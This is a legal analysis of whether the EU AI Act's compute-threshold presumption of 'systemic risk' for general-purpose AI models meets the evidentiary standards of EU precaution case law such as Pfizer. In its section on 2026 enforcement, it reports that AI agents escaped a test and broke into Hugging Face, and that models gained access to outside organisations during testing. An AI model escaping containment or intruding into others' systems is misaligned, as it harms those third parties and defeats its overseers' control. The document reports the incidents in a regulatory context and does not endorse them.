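# Whether the EU AI Act's systemic-risk classification of AI models meets EU case law on precaution

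## The systemic-risk rules and the precautionary principle in brief

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on the companies behind the most capable AI models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computing used to train them. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications on a chip), and nobody has to examine the model first. Yet EU courts have held since *Pfizer*, a 2002 judgment about antibiotics in animal feed, that an authority acting out of precaution needs a scientific risk assessment and may not rely on conjecture. So may the EU impose special duties on a model because of the computing used to train it, when nobody has assessed that model's risks?

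No court has yet decided whether the AI Act's systemic-risk classification meets EU case law on precaution. Working out the likely answer requires some knowledge of both the Act's rules on AI models and the precaution cases, which have so far had little to do with AI and concern beef, medicines and feed additives.

### What the status means for a provider

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules depend on how an AI system is used. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for some systems, such as software that scores exams or decides who gets a loan. It places few or no requirements on the rest.

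Chapter V of the Act instead regulates models whatever their eventual use. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Every provider of such a model, meaning the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market, must complete some basic paperwork. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists technical documentation and information for businesses that build on the model, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

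Models with systemic risk carry more. The definition of that risk, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reprints beside the law, is long. The risk has to be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". It has to have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it has to be able to spread at scale through the products that others make with the model. Under Article 55(1) of the *EU AI Act*, the provider of a model with this status must:

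- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models;
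- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Much of this consists of gathering information. Systemic-risk status does not ban a model, and a provider needs no permit before release. A defender of the threshold can therefore argue that the law uses a crude number to decide who has to do a risk assessment, and that the careful work comes afterwards. A critic can reply that evaluations and security are expensive, and that the EU makes the company pay for them before it has any evidence about the company's model.

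Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or, where they exist, European harmonised standards. A provider that does neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55* page. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

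Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission increasingly strong powers over providers. Under Article 91, it may ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up and anything else needed to check compliance (European Commission, *Article 91*, text of July 2026). The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model if the documents did not settle whether the provider complies, or to investigate systemic risks. It may bring in independent experts for this, as a recital confirms (Springlex, 2024). Article 93 lets it request measures from the provider, up to withdrawing the model from the EU market.

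An alert from the Scientific Panel, the 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can trigger these powers. It can also lead the Commission to designate a particular model as posing systemic risk, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation measures only where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The Act therefore requires evidence about the individual model before the Commission can request these measures, but not before the compute threshold triggers the Article 55 duties.

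Under Article 101, the Commission can fine companies that breach these duties up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. (The fixed sum is higher only for companies with a turnover below €500 million.) It can impose the same fines on companies that give false answers to its questions or fail to answer them, refuse access for an evaluation, or ignore a measure it has requested.

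### Precaution in EU law

The precautionary principle lets authorities act against a risk before anyone has fully proved that the risk is real or how serious it is. The EU treaties mention it only in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which makes it one of the foundations of EU environmental policy but doesn't define it. The AI Act is based mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which concerns the internal market rather than the environment.

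The courts extended the principle to health and safety. In 1996 the Commission banned exports of British beef because of BSE, or mad cow disease, when scientists thought it likely that the disease could pass to people but had not proved it. The United Kingdom and British farmers challenged the ban, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 1998. The court held that when the existence or extent of a risk to human health is uncertain, the EU institutions may take protective measures without waiting for the reality and seriousness of the risk to become fully apparent.

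*Artegodan* (2002) went further. The case concerned slimming drugs whose authorisations the Commission had ordered member states to withdraw. The General Court described precaution as a general principle of law that covers public health, safety and the environment and gives those interests precedence over economic ones. It still annulled the Commission's decision, which shows that the principle permits early action but does not make every early action lawful.

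The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes effects on health, safety, fundamental rights and "society as a whole". There is much less case law on precaution for the last two than for health and safety.

The Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle, of February 2000, is the nearest thing to an official manual. It is guidance, not legislation, though the EU courts have drawn on it. Under the Communication, precaution applies once someone has identified potentially dangerous effects and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, still leaves the risk uncertain. Any measure should be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen, non-discriminatory, and consistent with similar existing measures. Before adopting it, the authorities should examine the costs and benefits of acting and of doing nothing. They should review the measure as new data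 come in, and may also decide who has to produce the missing evidence.

Either side of an argument about AI models could quote the Communication. It allows rules that decide who has to produce the evidence, and making providers test their own models looks much like such a rule. But it also calls for a scientific evaluation first, and counting the arithmetic operations used to train a model does not evaluate any danger. A court case would probably depend on whether research linking compute to capabilities, and capabilities to harm, can provide that evaluation.

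### The two courts

Two courts in Luxembourg would deal with a dispute. The General Court hears companies' challenges to EU institutions, so a provider contesting a Commission decision would start there. It rules on both facts and law, and it decided *Pfizer* and *Artegodan* under its former name, the Court of First Instance.

The Court of Justice hears appeals from the General Court, on points of law only. It also answers national courts' questions about what an EU rule means or whether it is valid, and hears cases that member states bring against laws of the European Parliament and the Council. The beef ban reached the Court of Justice twice, first when the United Kingdom sued and again when an English court referred the farmers' challenge.

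In an ordinary challenge, the judges can annul a decision or leave it standing, but they do not write a new one. For fines, however, Article 101 of the AI Act allows them to cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, Soares put the AI Office's staff at 145, with 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 EU budget.

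The Commission's new powers took effect during a series of accidents. In July, agents running on two models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. By 26 August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) called this the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star. The report treats the requests as a preliminary step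 before any formal investigation.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the break-ins. Constantin (2026), relaying the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, wrote that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily and that the AI Office had found the documents insufficient. She noted that her own outlet had not verified the report.

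"Investigating" may be too strong a word. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, met Portuguese journalists on 9 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the first actions are always requests for information and that the Commission can also open investigations, which suggests that it had not opened one. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* reports her saying that all the companies had answered the first round of requests. On 6 November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, what had happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. The Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

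Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts the companies' tests outside the Act. But Article 55 lists development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test arguably meets that description when an agent breaks into another company's servers.

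That dispute is about the Act's scope, not about whether a model is classified as having systemic risk. The Commission can send an information request to the provider of any general-purpose model, whether or not the model has that classification. But its questions about evaluations and incident reports rest on Article 55, which binds only providers of models classified as having systemic risk. A company that wanted to deny those duties altogether would eventually have to challenge the classification. OpenAI and Anthropic seem unlikely to do so, since both signed the code.

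*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, have called on EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations, market removal and fines. They also complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the ones about compute. Public reports up to that date do not show the Commission fining a provider under these rules or designating a model, or anyone challenging a classification in court.

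Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI systems, but it did not amend the core systemic-risk rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists no amendments between Articles 50 and 56, so Articles 51 and 52, which govern classification, and Article 55 keep their 2024 wording.

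## How a model comes to be classified

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, in the wording of July 2026, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can acquire systemic-risk status. A model has the status if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. It also gets the status if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

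The compute threshold belongs to the first of these. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, and the systemic-risk status follows from those capabilities. The provider has the extra duties as soon as its model meets the condition.

Most of the practical detail on classification comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that disagrees with them will probably have to defend its reading to the Commission.

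### Counting the compute

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which according to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, includes the compute used for every activity meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training (the main run on a very large body of data), generating synthetic data and fine-tuning. The European Commission has turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that has contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. If a company privately generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It must also count the compute that went into any existing model weights it builds on.

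Providers may leave out compute spent on safety tests, failed experiments and synthetic data that anyone can access. They may also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a bigger one's outputs. This exclusion could matter a good deal, because a distilled model may gain much of its parent's ability while its own count stays under 10^25. The presumption would then not apply, and the Commission would have to designate the model instead.

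One of the two common ways to make the estimate is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one example, the Commission assumes H100 chips with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 10,000 chips would pass the threshold in about 23 days.

The other way starts from the model itself:

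compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments it trains on. The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The Commission accepts the formula as an approximation for large "dense" language models, which use all their parameters on every token.

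Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and the same training data would take about 6.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Meta could also have kept the larger model below it by stopping training after about 4.1 trillion tokens. The calculation does not take either model's capabilities into account.

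The Commission accepts any method of estimation as long as the provider believes the result is accurate within 30%. This margin does not affect Llama's classification, since 30% less would still be about 2.7 × 10^25, but it matters for models closer to the 10^25 threshold. A provider that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, and the Commission would still accept its estimate.

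### Notifying the Commission

Once a model meets the condition, the provider must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. The European Commission's *Article 52* page shows that the two weeks can start earlier, when it becomes known that the model *will* meet the condition. *Recital 112* explains that companies can tell in advance whether they will cross the threshold because they allocate compute long before training ends. It adds that early notice is especially important for open-source models, because protective measures may be harder to apply after release.

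The European Commission expects providers to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep tracking the model's compute even after release, because the Commission treats that provider's further development as part of the same model. Further training could therefore bring a model already on the market over the threshold.

The provider must include in its notification the information that demonstrates that the model meets the condition. For the threshold, this means an estimate to two significant figures and a description of the method. The Commission does not have to prove anything at this step. If the provider does not notify it, the Commission may designate the model once it learns of it, and may also fine the provider.

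Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This grace period should cover Llama 3.1.

The text is less clear about a model that matches the best ones but was trained with less compute. Article 52(1) ties the duty to notify to high-impact capabilities and does not mention the threshold, so one could read it as covering such a model. The Commission reads it more narrowly. Until it adopts a delegated act that adds benchmarks or other indicators, it considers that a company must notify only if its model crosses the threshold or if it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model using more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission concedes that few modifications are that large today. So a company that trained a very capable model with little compute apparently need not notify the Commission, even though Article 51(1)(a),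 read literally, automatically classifies the model as one with systemic risk.

### What a rebuttal may contain

With its notification, the provider may argue that its model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52(2), it must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments" demonstrating that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risks. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption.

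The more promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Systemic risks are by definition specific to such capabilities, so the classification does not apply to a model without them. The provider should submit benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how its training data was selected, which tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. Because the provider may notify the Commission before training the model, the benchmark results can be forecasts, for example extrapolations from smaller training runs.

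The Commission will check whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Article 52 does not contain that word, so a provider whose rebuttal failed because of it could complain that the Commission had set a stricter test in a non-binding document. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Rebuttal is presumably easier for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations than for one at 10^26.

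A provider can instead concede that its model has the capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The Commission has ruled out basing this argument on safeguards, which is what companies would most naturally do. If a provider has trained its model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, the Commission still considers the model to pose systemic risks, which the provider must continue to assess and mitigate. The refusals count towards compliance with Article 55 but do not exempt the provider from it.

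This is somewhat reasonable, because safeguards can fail and the Article 55 duties exist partly to ensure that someone tests them. The Commission accepts that a model with high-impact capabilities may pose no systemic risk, but it gives no example, so it is unclear what a successful argument of this kind would look like. A provider might argue that harm could not spread at scale because only a handful of customers will ever have access to its model, but we don't know whether the Commission would agree.

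Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft of its decision, hear the provider and give it access to the file. The final decision must state reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for these steps, and a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission rejects the rebuttal, the duties apply from the moment the model first met the condition. If it accepts the rebuttal, the duties end only when it informs the provider. Even a provider with a good case must therefore carry out the evaluations and pay for the security while it waits.

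Even after an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially, or if the Commission turns out to have relied on incomplete or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its decision, and it can still designate the model on other grounds later.

### Do high-impact capabilities suffice?

Lawyers disagree about whether a model with high-impact capabilities has systemic-risk status for that reason alone. Article 51(1) suggests that it does, since a model "shall be classified" if it meets either of two conditions, one of which is having those capabilities. Recital 111 also supports this reading.

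Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient for classification, because the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread at scale. Otherwise, they say, every frontier model would be classified as posing systemic risk, including one that cannot cause systemic harm, for example because its guardrails are near-perfect. The Commission refuses to consider this argument about guardrails.

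Article 52(2) lets a provider show that its model poses no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement", which would make no sense if capabilities settled the matter. This supports Hacker and his co-authors. But the same sentence treats such cases as exceptional and requires the provider to prove them, which supports the Commission's practice of treating capabilities as enough until somebody shows otherwise. The best reading is probably that systemic risk is a separate requirement, and that the provider of a model above the threshold has to disprove it. On that reading, the Commission would not need to assess such a model's risk unless the provider raised the point.

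A provider that did raise it would need to know what makes a risk "specific" to high-impact capabilities. If the word refers to whole categories of risk, hardly anything qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader reading, under which a risk qualifies if the most advanced models have the capability, even if many others have it too. They reluctantly conclude that the Act instead compares levels of risk, so that a risk counts as systemic when it is significantly greater in the most advanced models than in less advanced ones. If they are right, a provider could defend a powerful model by showing that it makes, say, a biological attack no more likely or severe than older models do. The Commission's objection to safeguards would not apply, because this evidence would concern the model's capabilities and their effects.

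They also think the Act wrongly treats two questions as one: which models can cause systemic harm, and which models should carry the Article 55 duties. A legislator may have good reasons to impose the duties only above a certain compute threshold, such as sparing small companies or providing a clear rule, without claiming that models below that threshold are harmless. They would like the Act to present the threshold openly as a choice about which models should carry the duties.

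### A fixed number for a moving frontier

The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, which keep changing. The European Commission accepts this and says it has no fixed level of capabilities in mind. The threshold, by contrast, stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

The threshold and the definition increasingly cover different models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Tens of models can hardly all match or exceed the most advanced ones. If the definition is taken literally, the presumption will be wrong for many of them, and providers will have to rebut it one model at a time, at their own expense.

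The word "exceptionally" in Article 52(2) implies that a model over the threshold is normally at the frontier. If most such models lag behind the frontier, a provider that proves its own model does too has not shown that the model is an exception. The Commission could count this against the provider, or it could conclude that the threshold is out of date. Recital 111 supports the second conclusion, since it requires thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

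Hacker and his co-authors complain of a "moving target problem", in which a model loses its systemic-risk status because better models appear, although it is as risky and as widely used as before. This follows from the definition, but in practice a model over the threshold seems more likely to keep the status even after better models appear. Article 52(2) lets the provider present its arguments "with its notification", and the Commission looks at whether the model was among the most advanced at that time. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines describe a way for the provider to argue later that the model is no longer among the most advanced.

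### Designation

A designation is a Commission decision about one model. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can make one on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel under Article 90(1)(a), but an alert does not oblige it to act. The panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

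Here the Commission has to make the case. Under *Recital 111* it must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those that the threshold captures, and it must base that finding on an overall assessment of the criteria in Annex XIII. The recital gives several of these criteria as examples, and Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* adds others. Together they include:

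- the number of parameters, which is a measure of the model's size;
- the quality or size of the training data set;
- the compute used for training, which the Commission can weigh even when it is below 10^25;
- the model's input and output modalities, meaning whether it handles text, images, sound or several of these;
- its autonomy and scalability, where autonomy concerns how far it can carry out a task without a person directing each step;
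- the tools it has access to, such as a web browser or a program that runs code;
- the number of business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Parameters, data and compute describe what went into a model, much as the threshold does. Autonomy and tools come closer to what the model can do, and user numbers indicate how far a fault could spread. The Commission could describe a model under all of these criteria without establishing how likely it is to harm anyone, and a decision written that way would be open to the objection that it contains no assessment of risk. A careful Commission would presumably add evidence about the likelihood of harm, some of which it can obtain through information requests to the provider.

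High user numbers alone may not be enough to classify a model as posing systemic risk. Article 51(1)(b) covers models with equivalent capabilities *or* an equivalent impact, which would seem to let the Commission designate a mediocre model that half of Europe uses. But Article 3(65) covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities, which a mediocre model lacks. For this reason, Hacker and colleagues believe that the criteria remain tied to the "most advanced" models. No court has ruled on the point, and a provider whose model was designated mainly for its popularity would surely raise it.

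Designation is most obviously useful for models that reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew attention to this possibility in early 2025. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown this was possible, and that the AI Office could designate models because of their capabilities. The firm thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating DeepSeek's model whether or not it met the compute threshold.

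When the Commission designates a model under the Annex XIII criteria, the duties begin on the day it informs the provider. When it designates a model because the provider failed to notify, the duties date back to when the model first met the condition.

A provider can later ask the Commission to reassess a designation under Annex XIII. *Article 52* requires the provider to wait at least six months after the decision and to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since then. The Commission must take the request into account, but it "may decide" whether to reassess. If it reassesses the designation and keeps it, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. This procedure covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4), so a provider whose model is classified because of its compute cannot use it.

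### The missing list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. No such list, and no decision designating a model, appears to be public, although the Commission has had the power to designate models and to accept or reject rebuttals since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

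The European Commission reports that its AI Office has received information from providers since 2025 and has held technical compliance dialogues with them. The Commission has not published which models the providers notified or whether any provider attempted a rebuttal.

Other public documents give little help in identifying which models have systemic-risk status. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that the Commission has not named the companies that received its safety questions in August. A provider's signature on the code of practice does not show that it has a systemic-risk model, because companies without one may also sign up to the commitments meant for those that do. Anyone can estimate a model's compute if the developer publishes the model's size and amount of training data, as Meta did for Llama 3.1. If the developer keeps those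 figures secret, outsiders have no official way to check whether the status applies.

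## What the Pfizer judgment requires

Under the AI Act, a model can acquire systemic-risk status before anyone has assessed how likely it is to cause harm. The leading EU judgment on how much evidence a precautionary measure needs is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (Case T-13/99), which the General Court delivered on 11 September 2002. The court rejected Pfizer's claim and explained what an authority has to do before it can rely on the precautionary principle.

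### An antibiotic in animal feed

The case was about virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers had been adding to animal feed in very small doses for more than thirty years because chickens, pigs and calves that eat it grow faster and need less feed to reach slaughter weight. According to the Court of First Instance's judgment, *Pfizer Animal Health / Consejo* (2002, official Spanish text), Pfizer was the world's only producer and made the drug at a factory in Belgium.

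Doctors did not prescribe virginiamycin, but it belongs to the streptogramins, a family of antibiotics that includes human medicines. French doctors had used one of these, pristinamycin, for thirty years, and a newer one, Synercid, did not yet have EU authorisation. Hospitals mainly relied on vancomycin, from another family, to treat dangerous infections with two kinds of bacteria, but those bacteria were increasingly resistant to it. Doctors rarely needed the human streptogramins, but if vancomycin failed, one of them might be the last drug left. The fear was that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to virginiamycin, that this resistance would reach people, and that the human streptogramins would then fail too.

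In January 1998 Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed, using a safeguard clause in the EU directive on feed additives. It relied on a report by its state veterinary laboratory, which thought it very likely that resistant bacteria could pass from animals to people. The laboratory conceded that there was no serious risk to public health at the time, because Danish doctors did not use streptogramins, but said the danger would arise if they started to. The next month Sweden asked the EU to withdraw the authorisation of virginiamycin and other antibiotics that farmers used to promote growth.

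The Commission put the Danish evidence to its expert advisers on animal feed, the Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition (SCAN). SCAN's opinion of 10 July 1998 went largely against Denmark. The committee saw no new evidence that streptogramin resistance passed from animal bacteria to bacteria in the human gut, and it concluded that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark. It shared the general concern about resistance genes building up in farm animals, but it thought a full risk assessment required figures on how much resistance was reaching people. It was firmly convinced that no harm would occur while scientists did that work, and that very probably none would occur for some years afterwards.

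A week later Denmark presented a new study of whether a resistance gene called satA could move between strains of bacteria in the guts of live rats. Denmark said the results supported its view that resistance could pass from animals to people under natural conditions. SCAN discussed the study in November and recorded in a single sentence that it added nothing new.

On 17 December 1998 the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, still withdrew the authorisation of virginiamycin and three other antibiotics. It described this as an interim measure and told the Commission to review it before the end of 2000. Pfizer sued the following month. The Court of First Instance (1999) refused to suspend the ban while the case was pending, and the case took more than three and a half years.

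### The evidence for each link

The Council had to support three linked claims: virginiamycin makes bacteria in animals resistant, this resistance passes to people, and human medicines then work less well.

The evidence was strongest for resistance in animals. Researchers had observed it in animals fed virginiamycin. The Danish laboratory also cited many signs that using the drug in pigs and chickens favoured resistant strains of *Enterococcus faecium*, one of the two bacteria of concern in hospitals.

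The transfer of resistance from animals to people was much harder to establish. The Danish laboratory pointed out that scientists had found the satA gene both in bacteria from animals and in bacteria from infected hospital patients in France. The gene may have spread from farms to hospitals, but French doctors also prescribed pristinamycin, which could have produced resistance on its own. The rat study was at most evidence that the gene could move between closely related bacteria inside a living mammal. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), an analysis of the judgment in the *German Law Journal*, notes that the court cited three studies the institutions had relied on for the link between feeding the antibiotic to animals and resistance in people.

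As for human medicines, the Council could point to cross-resistance, where bacteria resistant to one antibiotic in a family may also resist the others. But SCAN had a good counterexample in France and the United States, which allowed streptogramins in both farming and medicine. It observed that pristinamycin had remained usable there. Pfizer added that Danish hospitals were treating the relevant infections successfully, that new antibiotics would become available, and that the resistant bacteria infected only patients with already weak immune systems.

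The court rejected all of Pfizer's arguments. Doctors had observed antibiotic resistance worldwide, and the Council had to assess the risk for the whole EU, so Denmark's good record proved little. Resistance is also practically irreversible. The Council could therefore choose to keep as many antibiotics as possible effective, and protecting patients with weak immune systems was a good reason to do so.

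Both sides accepted that nobody had proved that streptogramin resistance passed from animals to people, or that it developed in people as a result (paragraph 41). But several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the use of antibiotics as growth promoters, either immediately or in stages. Some reports specifically advised banning those that doctors also used, or that caused cross-resistance to a human medicine. So the Council had at least some research supporting each step by which resistance might reach people, although the process as a whole was unproven.

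*Pfizer* suggests that a court reviewing the compute threshold would want some evidence, but not conclusive proof, that compute is linked to capabilities and that capabilities are linked to harm.

### How much evidence is enough

Pfizer accepted that the EU could in principle ban an antibiotic as a precaution, but complained that the Council had acted for political reasons without an adequate scientific basis. It also argued that the institutions could not insist on zero risk, because no company can prove that a chemical will never harm anyone.

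The court began, in paragraphs 139 to 142, by repeating the rule from the beef cases that the institutions may act before a risk is fully apparent. It added that they certainly need not wait until the harm happens. The risk assessment does not have to provide conclusive evidence either. The precautionary principle applies only when the science is uncertain, so it could never apply if conclusive evidence were required.

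However, an authority cannot base a measure on a purely hypothetical risk, founded on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified" (paragraph 143). The court agreed with Pfizer that zero risk is an impossible standard, since nobody can prove that antibiotics in feed carry no present or future risk (paragraph 145). If an authority could act on any risk it imagined, it could ban almost anything. The court considered conjecture especially inappropriate for products that already need authorisation before sale, as feed additives do. AI models need no such authorisation, so this reason would not help their providers.

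Paragraph 144 sets the standard that the Council had to meet. The risk must be "adequately backed up by the scientific data available at the time" of the measure. The court did not say how many studies this takes or how probable the harm has to be. The facts of the case are a better guide than the wording. Some laboratory findings, a plausible mechanism and the concern of several expert bodies were enough, even though the EU's own committee was not persuaded.

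In paragraphs 147 and 148 the court also distinguished a risk from a hazard. A hazard is any product or process that could have harmful effects, whereas a risk also depends on how probable those effects are. A risk assessment therefore has to estimate both the probability of the harm and its seriousness. For example, resistant bacteria in a pig are a hazard, and assessing the risk means estimating how often the bacteria or their genes reach people and how much harm they then do. This distinction raises a difficulty for a rule based on what an AI model can do, because a capability such as helping with a cyberattack looks more like a hazard than a risk.

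### What counts as a scientific assessment

The Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day as *Pfizer* and concerning another of the four antibiotics, contains nearly the same account of risk assessment. Experts identify a hazard, describe what it can do, estimate how much people are exposed to it, and then characterise the resulting risk. For virginiamycin, SCAN mainly lacked the estimate of exposure.

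An authority may act on an incomplete assessment when the possible harm exceeds what it considers acceptable for society. A complete assessment can take years of research, and the authority may need to act at very short notice. Even an incomplete assessment must be as thorough as the circumstances allow (*Pfizer*, paragraph 162). The authority must entrust it to experts, whose advice must meet standards of excellence, independence and transparency (paragraph 159).

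The court applied these standards fairly literally to the rat study. It did not count SCAN's one-sentence reaction as a scientific opinion, because the committee had not followed its own rules of procedure and had given no reasons that the institutions could use. The Council and the Commission argued that the Standing Committee for Feedingstuffs had also analysed the study, but the court did not accept this as scientific advice either. The Standing Committee consists of representatives of the member states, so it is not an independent scientific body, and it does not publish its analysis of scientific material.

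Neither body had therefore given proper scientific advice on the study that Denmark considered its best new evidence. The court nevertheless held that an authority may do without its committee's opinion in exceptional circumstances, if there are adequate guarantees of scientific objectivity. It found such circumstances here because SCAN's earlier opinion, the Danish data and Pfizer's comments had given the institutions enough information to take the study into account.

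### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The court divided risk assessment into two tasks (paragraph 149). Scientists estimate the risk, and the public authority decides how much risk society should accept. The authority sets the level of probability and seriousness above which it will take preventive measures (paragraph 151). It can consider how severe, widespread, lasting and reversible the harm would be, and how concrete the risk appears given current knowledge (paragraph 153).

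This is a wide discretion, although an authority may not use it to aim for zero risk (paragraph 152). It also helps explain why the Council and SCAN reached different conclusions from the same evidence. SCAN had found no *immediate* risk *in Denmark*. The Council was concerned about the longer term and the whole EU, and was less willing than SCAN to wait for better figures.

An authority can also depart from its experts' opinion. SCAN's role was to give the institutions the facts and a reasoned analysis, and its opinion did not bind them. The court wrote in paragraph 201 that "[s]cientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority". Its reasoning was partly democratic, since the Commission answers politically to the European Parliament, while the members of SCAN have no political responsibility.

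But an authority that disregards an opinion must explain why, and its reasons must be at a scientific level at least equal to the opinion's (paragraph 199). For example, it could not answer an expert committee's analysis of gene transfer by citing public worry about antibiotics.

The Council passed this test partly because, in the court's view, it had not really disregarded SCAN. The Council had relied mainly on points from SCAN's own analysis, while rejecting SCAN's conclusion. An authority that does this has less to explain than one that rejects its experts' findings altogether.

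### Manifest error of assessment

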